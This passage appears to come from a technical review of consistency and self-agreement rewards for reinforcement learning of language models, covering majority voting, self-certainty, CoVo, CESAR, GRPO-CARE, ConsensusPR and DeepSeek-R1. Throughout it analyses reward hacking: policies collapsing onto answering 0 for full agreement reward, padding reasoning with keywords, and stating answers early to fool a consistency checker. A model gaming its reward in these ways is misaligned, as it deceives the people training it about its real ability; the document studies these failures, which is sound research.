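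The vote can be much more accurate than a single response. Suppose a policy gives the right answer 40% of the time and six different wrong answers 10% of the time each. A single response is usually wrong, but the most common answer among 64 responses is almost always right, so a reward for matching it is nearly as accurate as one based on an answer key.

Liao and colleagues found that TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500 from 32.7% to 73.0%, and that of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 43.9% to 61.6%. Some of the gains probably come from the models learning to finish a response and mark its final answer. Qwen3-4B, for example, is a capable model but scored 0% on AIME 2024 before training and 36.4% afterwards.

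A related method, Intuitor, rewards confidence instead of agreement. It scores a response $o$ to a question $q$ by its self-certainty:

$$r = \frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|}\text{KL}\big(U \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q, o_{<i})\big)$$

$U$ is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary, so the reward is high when the policy puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each position. Neither reward depends on whether the answer is correct.

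### How a wrong majority grows

Suppose the policy gives a wrong answer with probability 0.6 and the right one with probability 0.4. The vote favours the wrong answer, whose odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If each update multiplies these odds by $e^{0.5}$, about 1.65, four updates nearly eliminate the right answer:

| Updates | Odds of the wrong answer | Probability of the wrong answer | Probability of the right answer |
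|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 11.1 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The factor comes from the KL penalty. With a penalty of weight $\beta$, the best policy gives each answer $y$ a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

With a reward of 1 for the majority answer, 0 for the other and $\beta = 2$, the odds rise by $e^{1/2}$.

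This calculation assumes that every update reaches the exact optimum and that the new policy becomes the reference for the next round. It also assumes that the vote always picks the more probable answer, but with 16 responses, the right answer would win the first vote outright about one time in seven.

If the reference stays fixed, the second update has the same optimum as the first, and the wrong answer stays at 0.71. But a fixed reference gives little protection at the weights researchers normally use. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, kept the reference fixed but set $\beta$ to 0.001. Leaving aside GRPO's rescaling of the rewards, the factor at the optimum is then $e^{1000}$. That optimum is a complete collapse onto one answer, although training approaches it in small steps.

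*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) states the general result as a proposition. Let $y^*$ be the policy's most probable answer to a problem $x$. If the most common sampled answer receives a reward of 1 and all others receive 0, gradient ascent drives $\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$ to 1. The policy then receives full reward even if $y^*$ is wrong. The paper's training objective includes a KL penalty towards the initial policy, which would keep the probability below 1, so the proposition strictly holds only when that penalty is absent or negligible.

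### Why wrong votes often do little harm

The example treats one problem alone, but a real update combines responses to many problems. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, measured how much a problem's own responses contribute to the change in the policy's output on that problem. With 64 to 128 problems per update, the share was below 1%, so almost all of the change came from responses to other problems, including on problems where the vote was wrong.

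In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems. Wilson and colleagues calculated that the majority-vote update would still raise the expected share of correct answers on 82% of those problems.

The harm from wrong votes depends on whether their errors push the policy in the same direction. If errors on different problems push it in unrelated directions, their sum grows with the square root of the number of problems, while the useful part of the update, which many problems share, grows in proportion to that number. In a large batch, quadrupling the number of problems therefore halves the relative error. Errors that push in the same direction grow as fast as the useful part, so increasing the batch size doesn't remove them.

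Random mistakes are the simplest case. Suppose a program flips each 0/1 reward $r$ with probability $\varepsilon$. The expected reward is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,r + \varepsilon\,(1-r) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,r$$

Subtracting the group mean removes the constant $\varepsilon$ and leaves the correct update scaled by $1-2\varepsilon$. With 20% of rewards flipped, the average update is 60% as large but points in the same direction.

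Wilson and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base by comparing the update from each reward with the update from known answers. They measured similarity with the cosine of the angle between the two updates, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and negative for opposing ones. Because they corrected the cosine for sampling noise, an estimate can slightly exceed 1.

| Reward | Responses with the wrong reward | Cosine with the known-answer update |
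|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Known answers, flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Known answers, flipped by response length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Known answers, flipped by response length | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Intuitor | not applicable | 0.902 |

The length rule flipped the rewards of the longest correct and the shortest wrong responses. It made as many mistakes as random flipping at a rate of 20.4%, but it pushed the policy towards short responses on every problem. Intuitor has a milder version of this fault because it favours confident responses on every problem. On two instruction-tuned Llama models, its cosine was only 0.76 to 0.79, even after a correction for length.

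Rewarding agreement with the majority answer can also correct problems where the majority is wrong, because training on one problem changes the model's answers to others. Among the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, Qwen3-4B-Base began with a wrong majority on 66. After 20 updates on other problems, it had a correct majority on 13 of these, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. Sharpening each problem's existing majority cannot explain this result.

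Still, the reward based on known answers produced a better model. After 20 updates, the accuracy of single responses on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 percentage points with majority votes and by 26.2 with known answers. The accuracy of the majority answer among 64 responses rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes, but to 84.5% with known answers. Voting mostly taught the model to give its majority answer more often, whereas known answers also made that answer correct more often.

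### Collapses in longer training

Twenty updates are too few to reveal a slow failure, but Wilson and colleagues' runs show an early warning sign. The average majority-vote reward began 0.09 above true accuracy. The gap grew to 0.15 in the run trained on votes but stayed between 0.09 and 0.10 in the run trained on known answers. The errors of successive updates also added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

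Rahman and colleagues trained small Qwen and Llama models for hundreds of steps on sets of 1,024 problems, with 64 problems in each update. They drew 16 responses for each vote and used eight of them for the update. Majority voting worked only for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had already seen a trillion additional tokens of mathematical text. When Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was trained on mathematics, its training reward rose while its test accuracy fell. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science problems before collapsing after 500 steps.

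By step 846, the Qwen2.5-3B policy was answering 0 to every question. On a problem about how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water for a given concentration, it calculated the correct result, 68.4 grams, and then gave 0 as its final answer. On a problem about a spinning wheel, it derived the right formula for the maximum speed and again answered 0. Each response received the full reward because every other response in its group also gave 0.

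Such a policy cannot recover under this reward, because GRPO's advantages are zero when all responses agree. The error also does not cancel across a batch, because always answering 0 raises agreement on every problem, unlike a miscalculation on one problem.

Rewarding confidence worked worse than rewarding agreement. Self-certainty, a measure of the model's confidence, led to collapse in every setting that Rahman and colleagues tried. Even Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which remained stable on mathematics with majority votes, collapsed after about 200 steps with self-certainty.

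Voting has also worked less well outside mathematics. When Liao and colleagues used TTRL to train a small model on logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, its accuracy fell from 52.1% to 48.6%. In *SIMIT*, Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2026) tested TTRL on 17 sets of questions about images, and the average relative gain was only 0.59%. They point out that open-ended answers can be worded differently but mean the same thing, which makes votes hard to count.

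Rahman and colleagues link the failures to unfaithful reasoning, meaning reasoning that does not support the answer that follows. To test this, they prepared Llama-3.2-3B in several ways before reinforcement learning. Training on 43,500 worked solutions with full reasoning made majority voting useful, but training on the same problems with only the final solutions did not. The gains were largest when the model had first been trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Worked solutions probably also make a model right more often, which alone would improve its votes, so faithfulness may not be the whole cause.

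### Keeping other answers in the sample

A common precaution against collapse is to reward exploration, for example by giving a bonus to rare answers. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) worked out how strong this incentive must be. They modelled the answers to a single problem and asked which policies are stable, meaning that training returns to them after a small disturbance.

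In their simplest case, the reward for an answer is the chance that another response agrees with it. Exploration pulls the policy towards equal probabilities for all $n$ possible answers, with strength $c$. There are three regimes:

- If $c < 1/n$, only collapsed policies are stable.
- If $c > n/(4(n-1))$, only policies spread over many answers are stable.
- Between these values, both kinds can be stable, and the starting policy decides the outcome.

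With ten possible answers, the boundaries are 0.10 and 0.28. For TTRL's majority reward with groups of 16, they are 0.36 and 0.77, so a strength that prevents collapse with one agreement reward may be far too weak with another. Preventing collapse also takes less strength than reversing it, because the strength needed rises as the leading answer gains probability, until its probability reaches one half. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes responses more random, changes only how fast the policy collapses.

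Suppose a group of responses is close to collapse, with 15 of 16 giving the same answer, and each response gets a rarity bonus of $c$ times the negative natural logarithm of its answer's share of the group. Each majority response earns $1 + c\ln(16/15)$ in total, and the odd one out earns $c\ln 16$. The rare answer earns more if $c > 1/\ln 15$, or about 0.37. In a group of $G$ responses where all but one agree, the threshold for $c$ is $1/\ln(G-1)$.

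This holds if the program adds the bonus before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If it adds the bonus afterwards, $c$ must be two to three times larger, because the division magnifies the agreement reward but not the bonus.

Exploration of this kind cannot correct a wrong majority. Hwang and Hwang prove that a pressure treating all answers alike leaves the order of their probabilities unchanged. In the earlier example, it could keep the right answer from vanishing but could not make it more probable than the wrong one.

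They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with TTRL on MATH-500, and the measured threshold was close to the predicted one. The bonus prevented collapse and increased the share of problems with at least one correct answer among 32 responses. However, it lowered the accuracy of single responses, so the tradeoff is worthwhile only if something else can later pick out the right answer.

The theory leaves out the influence of other problems, which dominated in Wilson and colleagues' measurements. It should fit best when a model trains repeatedly on a small set of problems, as is often the case with TTRL. Liao and colleagues, for example, trained on the same 30 AIME problems 80 times. Wilson and colleagues warn that errors may accumulate when a model trains repeatedly on the same problems.

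### Rewarding steady reasoning

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, CoVo, ignores how many responses give an answer and looks at how steadily the reasoning leads to it. A program first splits a response into steps. The state $s_i$ is the problem plus the first $i$ steps. For each state, the program computes its distance to every final answer $y$ that any response in the group gave:

$$d(s_i, y) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{j=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta\big(y_j \mid s_i, y_{<j}\big)$$

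The distance between a state and an answer is small if the policy, stopped at that state, would be likely to write that answer. Consistency is the share of states whose closest answer is the one the response gives. Volatility is the position of the last state that was closer to another answer, divided by the number of states.

Suppose the group contains only the answers 8 and 9, and two responses have five states each, numbered from 0:

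| Response | Closest answer at each state | Consistency | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers 8 | 9, 9, 8, 8, 8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Answers 9 | 9, 9, 9, 8, 9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

On MATH-500, volatility averaged 0.27 for correct responses and 0.82 for wrong ones. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, consistency averaged 0.82 for correct responses and 0.24 for wrong ones.

The simpler version of the reward subtracts each response's volatility from its consistency and averages the result over all responses with the same answer. In the example, the answer 8 gets a reward of 0.4 and the answer 9 gets 0.2. Zhang and colleagues prefer a version that represents each response as a vector whose length is the response's consistency and whose angle, in radians, is its volatility. The reward is the length of the average vector. They also add a curiosity bonus for less predictable steps.

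Volatility has little effect on the reward in the arrow version. If only one response gives an answer, the reward equals that response's consistency, regardless of its angle, so 8 gets 0.6 and 9 gets 0.8, whereas the simpler version gives 8 the higher reward. If several responses give the same answer, differences in angle can shorten their average arrow by at most 12%, and high volatility doesn't lower the reward if they are all equally volatile. The formula does not support Zhang and colleagues' claim that both versions respond to volatility in the same direction.

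They trained three models on mathematics problems without answers. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge:

| Model | Before training | Known answers (GRPO) | TTRL | CoVo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 41.8% | 45.3% | 45.3% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 51.8% | 54.4% | 54.4% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.1% | 63.7% | 63.5% | 64.0% |

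CoVo did about as well as training on known answers, but so did TTRL. On both Qwen models, more than half of CoVo's lead over TTRL comes from one problem in AMC-23. The training curves for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct are better evidence for CoVo. There, CoVo's reward continued to identify correct responses while performance under majority voting collapsed.

CoVo could in principle have caught the early stages of the collapse onto 0. While some responses still answered 68.4 grams, the states of a response that ended in 0 would have been closer to 68.4 than to 0. Once every response answers 0, CoVo has no other answer to compare with, and consistency is perfect. CoVo also relies on the policy's own probabilities, so if the policy gives a wrong answer a high probability from the first step, its reasoning will look steady.

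### Checking the votes with a tool

Liao and colleagues' method, T³RL, uses evidence from outside the policy. A second language model turns the calculations in each response into a short Python program. If the program's output matches the response's answer, that response gets $\omega$ votes instead of one. The answer with the most votes becomes the training label.

With $\omega = 5$, suppose ten responses give the same wrong answer and none passes the check, while six give the right answer and three of those pass. The wrong answer gets 10 votes, and the right one gets 3 + 3 × 5 = 18.

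T³RL was more accurate than TTRL in all 15 comparisons, which covered five models and three mathematics benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it raised accuracy from TTRL's 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024 and from 73.0% to 74.6% on MATH-500. Many of the other gains were smaller than the variation between repeated evaluations. On the logic puzzles, where a program can check a solution exactly, T³RL reached 78.5%, compared with 48.6% for TTRL.

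Both the second model and the Python program contributed to the AIME result. Accuracy was 18.3% when the second model judged responses without running code. It was 16.7%, only slightly better than plain voting, when the policy checked its own responses by running code.

The second model's verdicts on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's responses were right 73.2% of the time, so counting only the responses that passed worked less well than giving them extra votes. A very weak checker can make the labels less stable than they are under ordinary voting. The program also follows the response's own reasoning, so it can catch an arithmetic slip but may confirm a wrong answer that comes from misreading the question. If many responses misread the question in the same way, the extra votes would strengthen the wrong majority.

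Kaya and colleagues get labels without voting. In their method, the model invents practice problems similar to the test question and chooses each answer before creating the matching image, so it has a label without solving the problem. However, the image may not support the intended answer. Fine-tuning on these problems gave an average relative gain of 6.39% on the 17 image benchmarks.

Agreement is also safer to reward when the votes come from a model other than the one being trained. In the ScalePRM study, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues compared their automatic step labels with their own judgements on 788 steps. Labels from a majority of 16 checks by a fixed model matched their judgements on 89% of the steps, compared with 76% for labels from a single check. The model being trained could still game the PRM that learned from these labels, but it could not change the votes by repeating one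 answer.

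## Adding a consistency reward to a correctness reward

Developers who have an answer key can reward correct answers and add a smaller reward for agreement. A policy then misses the larger reward if it gives the same wrong answer every time, which was the main failure when agreement was the only reward.

The added reward can measure agreement within one response or between several responses, and the two catch different mistakes. Suppose a model listens to a recording and has to say how many times a telephone rings:

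| Mistake | Agreement within one response | Agreement between responses |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning counts three rings, but the answer is 2 | Detects the contradiction | Detects it only if other attempts answer differently |
| The reasoning is confused and the answer is a lucky guess | Detects it unless the reasoning ends by stating the guess | Detects it if other attempts guess differently |
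| Every attempt counts an echo as a fourth ring and answers 4 | Misses it | Misses it |

Both measures miss the echo because the reasoning supports the answer and all the attempts agree. Only the correctness reward penalises that mistake.

### A reward with five terms

In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs*, Fan, Ren and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that accepts sound as well as text, on multiple-choice questions about recordings. Before this training, the model scored lower on MMAU Test-mini, a benchmark of 1,000 questions about speech, music and other sounds, when it reasoned first (65.2%) than when it answered directly (68.6%).

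They called their method CESAR and used this reward:

$$R = 5R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{consistency}} + R_{\text{keywords}} + R_{\text{length}}$$

| Term | How the program computes it | Range in the formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 if the chosen option is correct | 0 or 1 |
| Format | 1 if the reasoning and the answer are in the right tags | 0 or 1 |
| Consistency | Word overlap of the reasoning with the answer, plus its overlap with the question and options | 0 to 2 |
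| Keywords | Number of listed words and phrases that appear in the reasoning | 0 upwards |
| Length | 1 minus the length of the reasoning divided by 256 | 0 to 1 |

The overlap between two texts is the number of words they share divided by the word count of the longer text. The keyword lists cover orderly analysis ("first", "considering the options"), logic ("therefore", "suggests") and sound ("pitch", "chord", "siren"). Each keyword counts once, however often it appears. The length term is a bonus that shrinks as the reasoning gets longer, although the paper calls it an overthinking penalty.

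CESAR samples eight responses per question. It subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so small differences in the minor reward terms stay small.

### Whether a wrong answer can earn more than a correct one

If every term runs from 0 to 1, a wrong answer earns at most 4 points and a correct one at least 5. Fan and colleagues write in an appendix that they scaled each reward to this range, but their formulas for the consistency and keyword rewards don't include that limit.

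Under the formulas as written, a wrong answer can score higher than a correct one. Suppose the speaker in a recording is a man. One response leaves the reasoning empty and answers "man". It earns 5 points for accuracy, 1 for format and 1 for length, for a total of 7. Another response answers "woman" after this reasoning: "Given the audio, the pitch and tone are typically those of a woman. Therefore, woman is the best fit." The reasoning contains seven listed keywords. If each is worth 1 point, the response earns 7 for keywords, 1 for format and about 0.9 for length, for a total of about 8.9 before any consistency reward.

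CESAR became more accurate during training, so the keyword term probably had some limit. Even so, if every answer in a group is wrong, the minor terms determine which one training favours.

### What each term contributed

CESAR scored 77.1% on MMAU Test-mini. Ke-Omni-R, a model trained from the same starting point with rewards for accuracy and format only, scored 74.6%. CESAR also led by about two points on three other audio benchmarks. To measure the contribution of each part, Fan and colleagues removed the parts one after another:

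| Version | With reasoning | Answering directly |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 77.1% | 73.7% |
| Without the length term | 76.5% | 75.0% |
| Also without reworded training questions | 76.2% | 74.8% |
| Also without keywords | 75.2% | 74.0% |
| Also without consistency (Ke-Omni-R) | 74.6% | 74.5% |
| Untrained model | 65.2% | 68.6% |

Most of the improvement over the untrained model came from ordinary reinforcement learning. The consistency term added six correct answers (0.6 points), and keywords added ten. Differences this small could be due to chance, especially since Fan and colleagues tried a range of limits on reasoning length and reported each model's best score. Ke-Omni-R also trained on a music dataset that CESAR did not use, so the last comparison does not isolate the effect of the consistency term.

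Fan and colleagues report that reasoning helps by 3.4 points with the full method, compared with 1.5 points without the length term. They interpret this difference as the model learning when to reason. But most of the difference comes from direct answers getting worse, from 75.0% to 73.7%, when the length term is added.

### How a policy could game the keywords and the word overlap

A policy can write "therefore" without deducing anything. The length term hardly discourages this, because an extra token subtracts only 1/256, or about 0.004 points. Even if the program divided the keyword count by 66, the number of keywords the paper lists, a one-token keyword would add 0.015 points, about four times what the length term subtracts.

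One of the paper's examples may show this habit. The correct answer to a question about a chord is "A:min/P5". After "considering the options", CESAR's reasoning identifies this as a minor chord and P5 as a perfect fifth. The passage contains five listed keywords and explains the notation, but it contains no description of the audio. The paper presents it as a good use of musical knowledge.

A model can easily satisfy the consistency term by copying the question and options into its reasoning. The term can also miss contradictions it is meant to prevent. In the paper's telephone example, Ke-Omni-R counts "three" rings and answers 2, while CESAR counts "three" and answers 3. Neither answer shares a word with its reasoning, so both responses score zero for agreement between reasoning and answer unless the program converts number words to digits.

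Fan and colleagues ask whether the policy learned a skill or exploited the reward. Their main evidence is that GPT-4o Audio preferred CESAR's reasoning to Ke-Omni-R's in 63.9% of comparisons, counting each tie as half a win. Fan, Ren and colleagues (2026) added a human comparison in the conference version of the paper. Three annotators judged each pair of responses without knowing the correct answer or which model wrote which response. CESAR won 63.1% of the comparisons, lost 14.8% and tied the rest.

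This is good evidence that people find the reasoning better, and the gains on other benchmarks suggest that the model did not just learn to use keywords. But phrases such as "considering the options" may also impress judges. A more direct test would add keywords to finished responses and check whether the judges' preferences change, or compare versions trained with and without the keyword term.

### Checking whether the reasoning leads to the answer

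In *GRPO-CARE*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2025) measured agreement between reasoning and answer by probability instead of shared words. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to watch first-person videos and choose the next action. After training on correctness alone, the model's reasoning adequately supported its answer in only 57.9% of cases, according to GPT-4.1. In one case, the reasoning suggested moving a golf ball to the tee, but the model chose hitting it with the club.

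In their method, a second model reads the question, the video and the policy's reasoning. It is a copy of the policy that changes only slowly during training. If $p$ is the average probability it gives to the tokens of the policy's answer, the reward is

$$R = R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{format}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{accuracy}}\;\mathbf{1}\big[p \ge \bar{p} - 0.01\big]$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the mean for the correct responses in the group. The method treats any probability above 0.95 as 0.95, so that the policy gains nothing by pushing it higher. As in ReCode, only correct answers can earn the bonus. CESAR has no such condition.

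The method also drops the KL penalty, and Chen and colleagues tested that change separately:

| Training | Accuracy on the hardest questions | Reasoning supports the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 46.7% | 57.9% |
| GRPO without the KL penalty | 51.3% | 70.0% |
| Bonus proportional to $p$ | 50.6% | 80.3% |
| Bonus if the second model reaches the correct answer from the reasoning | 49.4% | 86.4% |
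| GRPO-CARE | 53.4% | 82.4% |

Dropping the penalty accounts for 4.6 of the 6.7 points gained in accuracy and about half the gain in agreement. The version with the highest agreement was less accurate than the one trained without a consistency bonus. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the randomness introduced when the second model writes a new answer.

A policy could game this measure by ending any line of reasoning with "so the answer is B". The second model would then give B a high probability, however weak the argument before it. This would remove contradictions between reasoning and answer, but the reasoning could still be unsound.

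### Resampling the end of a response

A policy can guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question. In *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that training on geometry problems raised accuracy by 12.0% when the answers were open-ended but by only 5.6% when the same kind of problem was multiple-choice.

Their method, self-consistency sampling, tests whether a line of reasoning keeps leading to the same option. The program cuts off the end of a response, often keeping the first 80%, and adds slight noise to the image. The policy then finishes the response several times. If $N$ is the number of continuations and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of different options they reach, the response earns

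$$r_{\text{con}} = c\,\frac{N - |\mathcal{A}|}{N}$$

in addition to its accuracy and format rewards, where $c$ is a weight. With four continuations, the reward is $0.75c$ if they all choose C and $0.25c$ if they choose C, C, B and D. Wrong responses can earn it too. With four continuations and equal format rewards, a correct answer is sure to outscore a wrong one only if $c$ is below 4/3.

The method makes three assumptions:

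- Each question has exactly one correct line of reasoning.
- Every line of reasoning ends at one of the options.
- Correct reasoning always leads to the correct option, while incorrect reasoning may lead to any option.

The first is doubtful, since many problems have several valid solutions. To check the third, Wang and colleagues took 100 soundly reasoned responses from each of six benchmarks, removed only the final answer and had the model finish each response four times. The model chose an average of 1.0 to 1.1 different options per response. This is weak support, because the remaining text still contained all the reasoning.

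They did not test whether continuations of incorrect reasoning reach different answers. If incorrect reasoning leads to each of four options equally often, four continuations reach 2.73 different options on average, and the reward is about $0.32c$. But if a misreading leads to the same wrong option 90% of the time, the average is 1.38 and the reward is about $0.66c$, close to the maximum of $0.75c$. A policy could also get the maximum by stating its choice early, so that every continuation repeats it.

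Wang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct with four training algorithms. The table gives average accuracy over six benchmarks:

| Training algorithm | Correctness and format | With consistency reward | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 57.8% | 65.5% | 7.7 points |
| REINFORCE++ | 60.9% | 62.9% | 2.0 points |
| REINFORCE++-baseline | 61.3% | 63.0% | 1.7 points |
| GRPO | 63.6% | 64.5% | 0.9 points |

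Much of the 7.7-point gain comes from a weak baseline. Ordinary RLOO training had lowered accuracy on ScienceQA, one of the benchmarks, from 73.7% to 53.9%, and adding the consistency reward brought it back only to 68.8%. Nearly all of the REINFORCE++ gain also came from ScienceQA. Wang and colleagues repeated the runs with the consistency reward three times and got similar scores, but report no repeats of the baselines.

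People also checked correct answers for faulty reasoning. They found it in 25.0% of correct answers before training and 21.2% after training with the consistency reward. They did no similar check after training on correctness alone, so the consistency reward may not be the cause of the drop. Training also took 38% longer, although the paper's abstract describes the extra computation as negligible.

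### Rewarding intermediate results that correct solutions share

*ConsensusBench* (Yan, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares a response with solutions that other models wrote in advance. The team collected correct solutions to each problem from five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and dropped problems with fewer than three. GPT-5.2 then extracted the intermediate results that the solutions had in common, called consensus nodes, and wrote each in several forms. The team removed nodes that only restated the problem and favoured those with numbers or formulas. The training set has 3,870 problems with an average of 7.6 nodes each.

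During training, a program standardises the notation and searches the response for each node. The share it finds is the node coverage, $n$. If $a$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the reward, called ConsensusPR, takes one of three forms:

- **Linear:** $0.5a + 0.5n$.
- **Maximum:** the larger of $a$ and $n$.
- **Curriculum:** $n$ alone at first, then $a$ alone.

The consensus is fixed before training, so the policy cannot shift it. But the program checks only whether a result appears, not whether the policy derived it. An unsound step would also become a node if the correct solutions shared it.

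The table gives accuracy on the ConsensusBench test set:

| Policy and algorithm | Correctness only | Linear | Maximum | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 83.0% | 84.7% | 84.5% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, DAPO | 84.1% | 84.9% | 84.9% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 81.7% | 85.2% | 87.6% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, DAPO | 85.1% | 85.2% | 88.6% | 89.7% |

ConsensusPR beat training on correctness alone in 11 of these 12 comparisons. However, 71% of the test problems are grade-school problems from GSM8K, on which the 8B policy did surprisingly badly when trained with GRPO and correctness alone. It scored 79.1%, while the 4B policy trained the same way scored 92.1%. The curriculum raised the 8B policy's GSM8K score to 88.7%, which accounts for most of that policy's gain in the table. Its MATH-500 score rose by only 0.6 points.

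It is also unclear whether the policies improved because they reached more nodes. In both DAPO runs with the curriculum, accuracy rose by at least three points while node coverage fell slightly.

Yan and colleagues warn that the linear reward may lead a policy to delay its answer and collect more nodes. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, the 4B policy's average response length under DAPO rose from 357 to 2,219 tokens with the linear reward, but only to 736 with the maximum. When they rewarded node coverage alone, coverage reached 79.8%, the highest in that comparison, but accuracy fell to 65.0%.

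A valid but unusual solution may not contain the shared results. Suppose a problem has eight nodes, and a group contains two ordinary correct solutions, one unusual correct solution and one wrong solution:

| Response | Nodes found | Linear | Maximum | Curriculum, first stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, usual method (two responses) | 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correct, unusual method | 2 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
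| Wrong | 6 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

With the linear reward, GRPO gives the unusual solution an advantage of −0.47, so training discourages it even though it is correct. In the first stage of the curriculum, the unusual solution gets a lower reward than the wrong one. Only the maximum rewards both methods equally.

Yan and colleagues argue that consensus nodes allow for different valid solutions, but their tests of strong models suggest that the nodes allow only limited variation. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-pro both answered about 95% of the test problems correctly, yet GPT-5.2 covered 86.3% of the nodes and DeepSeek-V4-pro only 73.6%. Yan and colleagues interpret the differences in coverage as a sign that the models' reasoning could improve. But GPT-5.2 helped write the solutions and chose the nodes, while DeepSeek-V4-pro did neither, so the gap may instead reflect a different way of solving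 the problems or writing out the steps.

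## What DeepSeek and Google report from training large models

Most of the experiments so far used policies with fewer than 10 billion parameters. DeepSeek and Google have also reported results from training their own leading models, but their reports contain fewer controlled comparisons than the academic papers, and outsiders can check fewer of their claims.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 had no process reward model

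The Chinese company DeepSeek released the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, and *Nature* published the research that September. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) first describes R1-Zero, an experimental version that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. Its base model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek trained it with GRPO for 10,400 steps, each with 32 problems and 16 responses per problem.

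The reward was an equally weighted sum of a verifiable accuracy reward and a format reward. The format reward only required the policy to put its reasoning between tags. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Guo and colleagues used no neural outcome or process reward model for reasoning tasks because they had observed that policies game such models in large-scale training. They add that retraining a reward model takes a lot of compute and complicates training. These reasons are connected, because once a policy finds a weakness in a fixed reward model, the developer has to retrain that model or stop training. One of the PURE policies began to game its PRM at step 270, and R1-Zero trained for nearly 40 times that many steps.

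R1-Zero shows that a reward for correct answers is enough to produce strong reasoning in a large model. It does not show that adding a process reward would have made the model worse, and adding one did help in some of the smaller experiments. DeepSeek's objection is also to reward models in general. The example of gaming in the paper's main text involved a reward model for human preferences, which DeepSeek used for general requests. Because longer training against it could lead to gaming, DeepSeek used it only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. Outsiders can download R1 but cannot inspect the internal trials that led DeepSeek to distrust reward models.

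The decision also depended on having answer keys and test cases. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that tasks such as writing have no reliable scoring rule, and that when a model scores them instead, the policy can exploit those scores more easily as training goes on. They call reinforcement learning on such tasks an open challenge.

### Rewards for the language and safety of R1's reasoning

DeepSeek did reward some features of R1's reasoning. R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese, so the training of R1 included a language consistency reward:

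$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the reasoning}}$$

The language consistency reward measures the share of words in the target language, so a false step in English scores as well as a true one. It does not check whether answers agree with each other or with the reasoning. Guo and colleagues found that it made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance. GRPO's normalisation may have contributed to the drop, since among 16 correct and well-formatted responses, training would favour one with 99% English words over a better-argued one with 97%.

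R1's training on general requests also used a safety reward model, which scored the reasoning and the final summary together. The helpfulness reward model scored only the summary, because DeepSeek wanted to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning.

### A grader for proofs

Ten months after R1, DeepSeek published *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which describes a model trained to write mathematical proofs. Its reward for reasoning did come from another model. Proof problems often state the conclusion to be reached, so there is no final answer to match. A rule-based outcome reward cannot tell a sound proof from a bad one.

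Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 proof problems from mathematics contests and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of these proofs, giving 1 to complete and rigorous proofs, 0.5 to broadly sound proofs with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to proofs with a fatal error.

The team then trained a verifier, which is a generative reward model that receives the problem and the whole proof, describes any faults and gives a score. If the mathematicians' score was $s$ and the verifier's was $s'$, the verifier earned

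$$R_V = R_{\text{format}}\,\big(1 - |s' - s|\big)$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the assessment has the required form and 0 otherwise.

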